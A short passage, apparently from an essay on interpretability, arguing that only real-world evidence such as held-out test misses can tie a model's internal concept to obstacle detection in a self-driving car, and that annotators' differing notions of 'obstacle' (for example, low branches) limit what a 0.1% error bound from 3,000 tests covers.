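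The strictest view is that only evidence about the world can connect a variable with obstacles. This seems right for a self-driving car, because neither a proof about the head nor a perfect response to corrections makes the detection premise more likely to be true. Supporters of concept supervision disagree with this view less than it sounds, because concept labels are records of what people saw in a scene, and people usually count misses on a held-out set of them. The two views differ on whether the labels describe individual images, whether they cover the scenes the car will encounter, and how many misses are acceptable in the application.

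Even good evidence about obstacles depends on what the annotators counted as one. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that annotations often come from general sources, and that annotators may not have meant the same thing by a word as the person who relies on the model. For example, an engineer might expect the car to brake for a low branch, but an annotator might not mark it as an obstacle. If the annotators never marked low branches, the 3,000 tests contain none, and the 0.1% bound does not cover them.
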